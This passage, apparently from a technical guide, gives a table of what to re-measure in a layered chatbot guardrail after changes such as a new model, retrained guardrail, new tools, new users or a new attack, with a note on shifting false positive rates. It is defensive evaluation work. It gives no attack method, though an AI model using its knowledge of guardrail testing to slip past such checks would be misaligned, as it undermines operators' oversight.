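
| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New target model, fine-tuning or system prompt | The model's answers, the gain of every layer, and the false refusals of the whole system |
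| Retrained guardrail or new threshold | The guardrail's verdicts on stored harmful requests and on harmless traffic |
| New input type or tool | Every layer, on harmful and harmless requests that use it |
| New users, language or subject | The false positive rate, and the types of harmful request in the test set |
| New attack | The complete system, with the text or images the attacker would send |

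A change of users can matter even when the software stays the same. Karne's 1% thresholds blocked 2.0% to 3.6% of the prompts in a second chatbot collection. A model behind a commercial API can also change without notice, so operators who rely on one should rerun a small fixed set of requests on a schedule.
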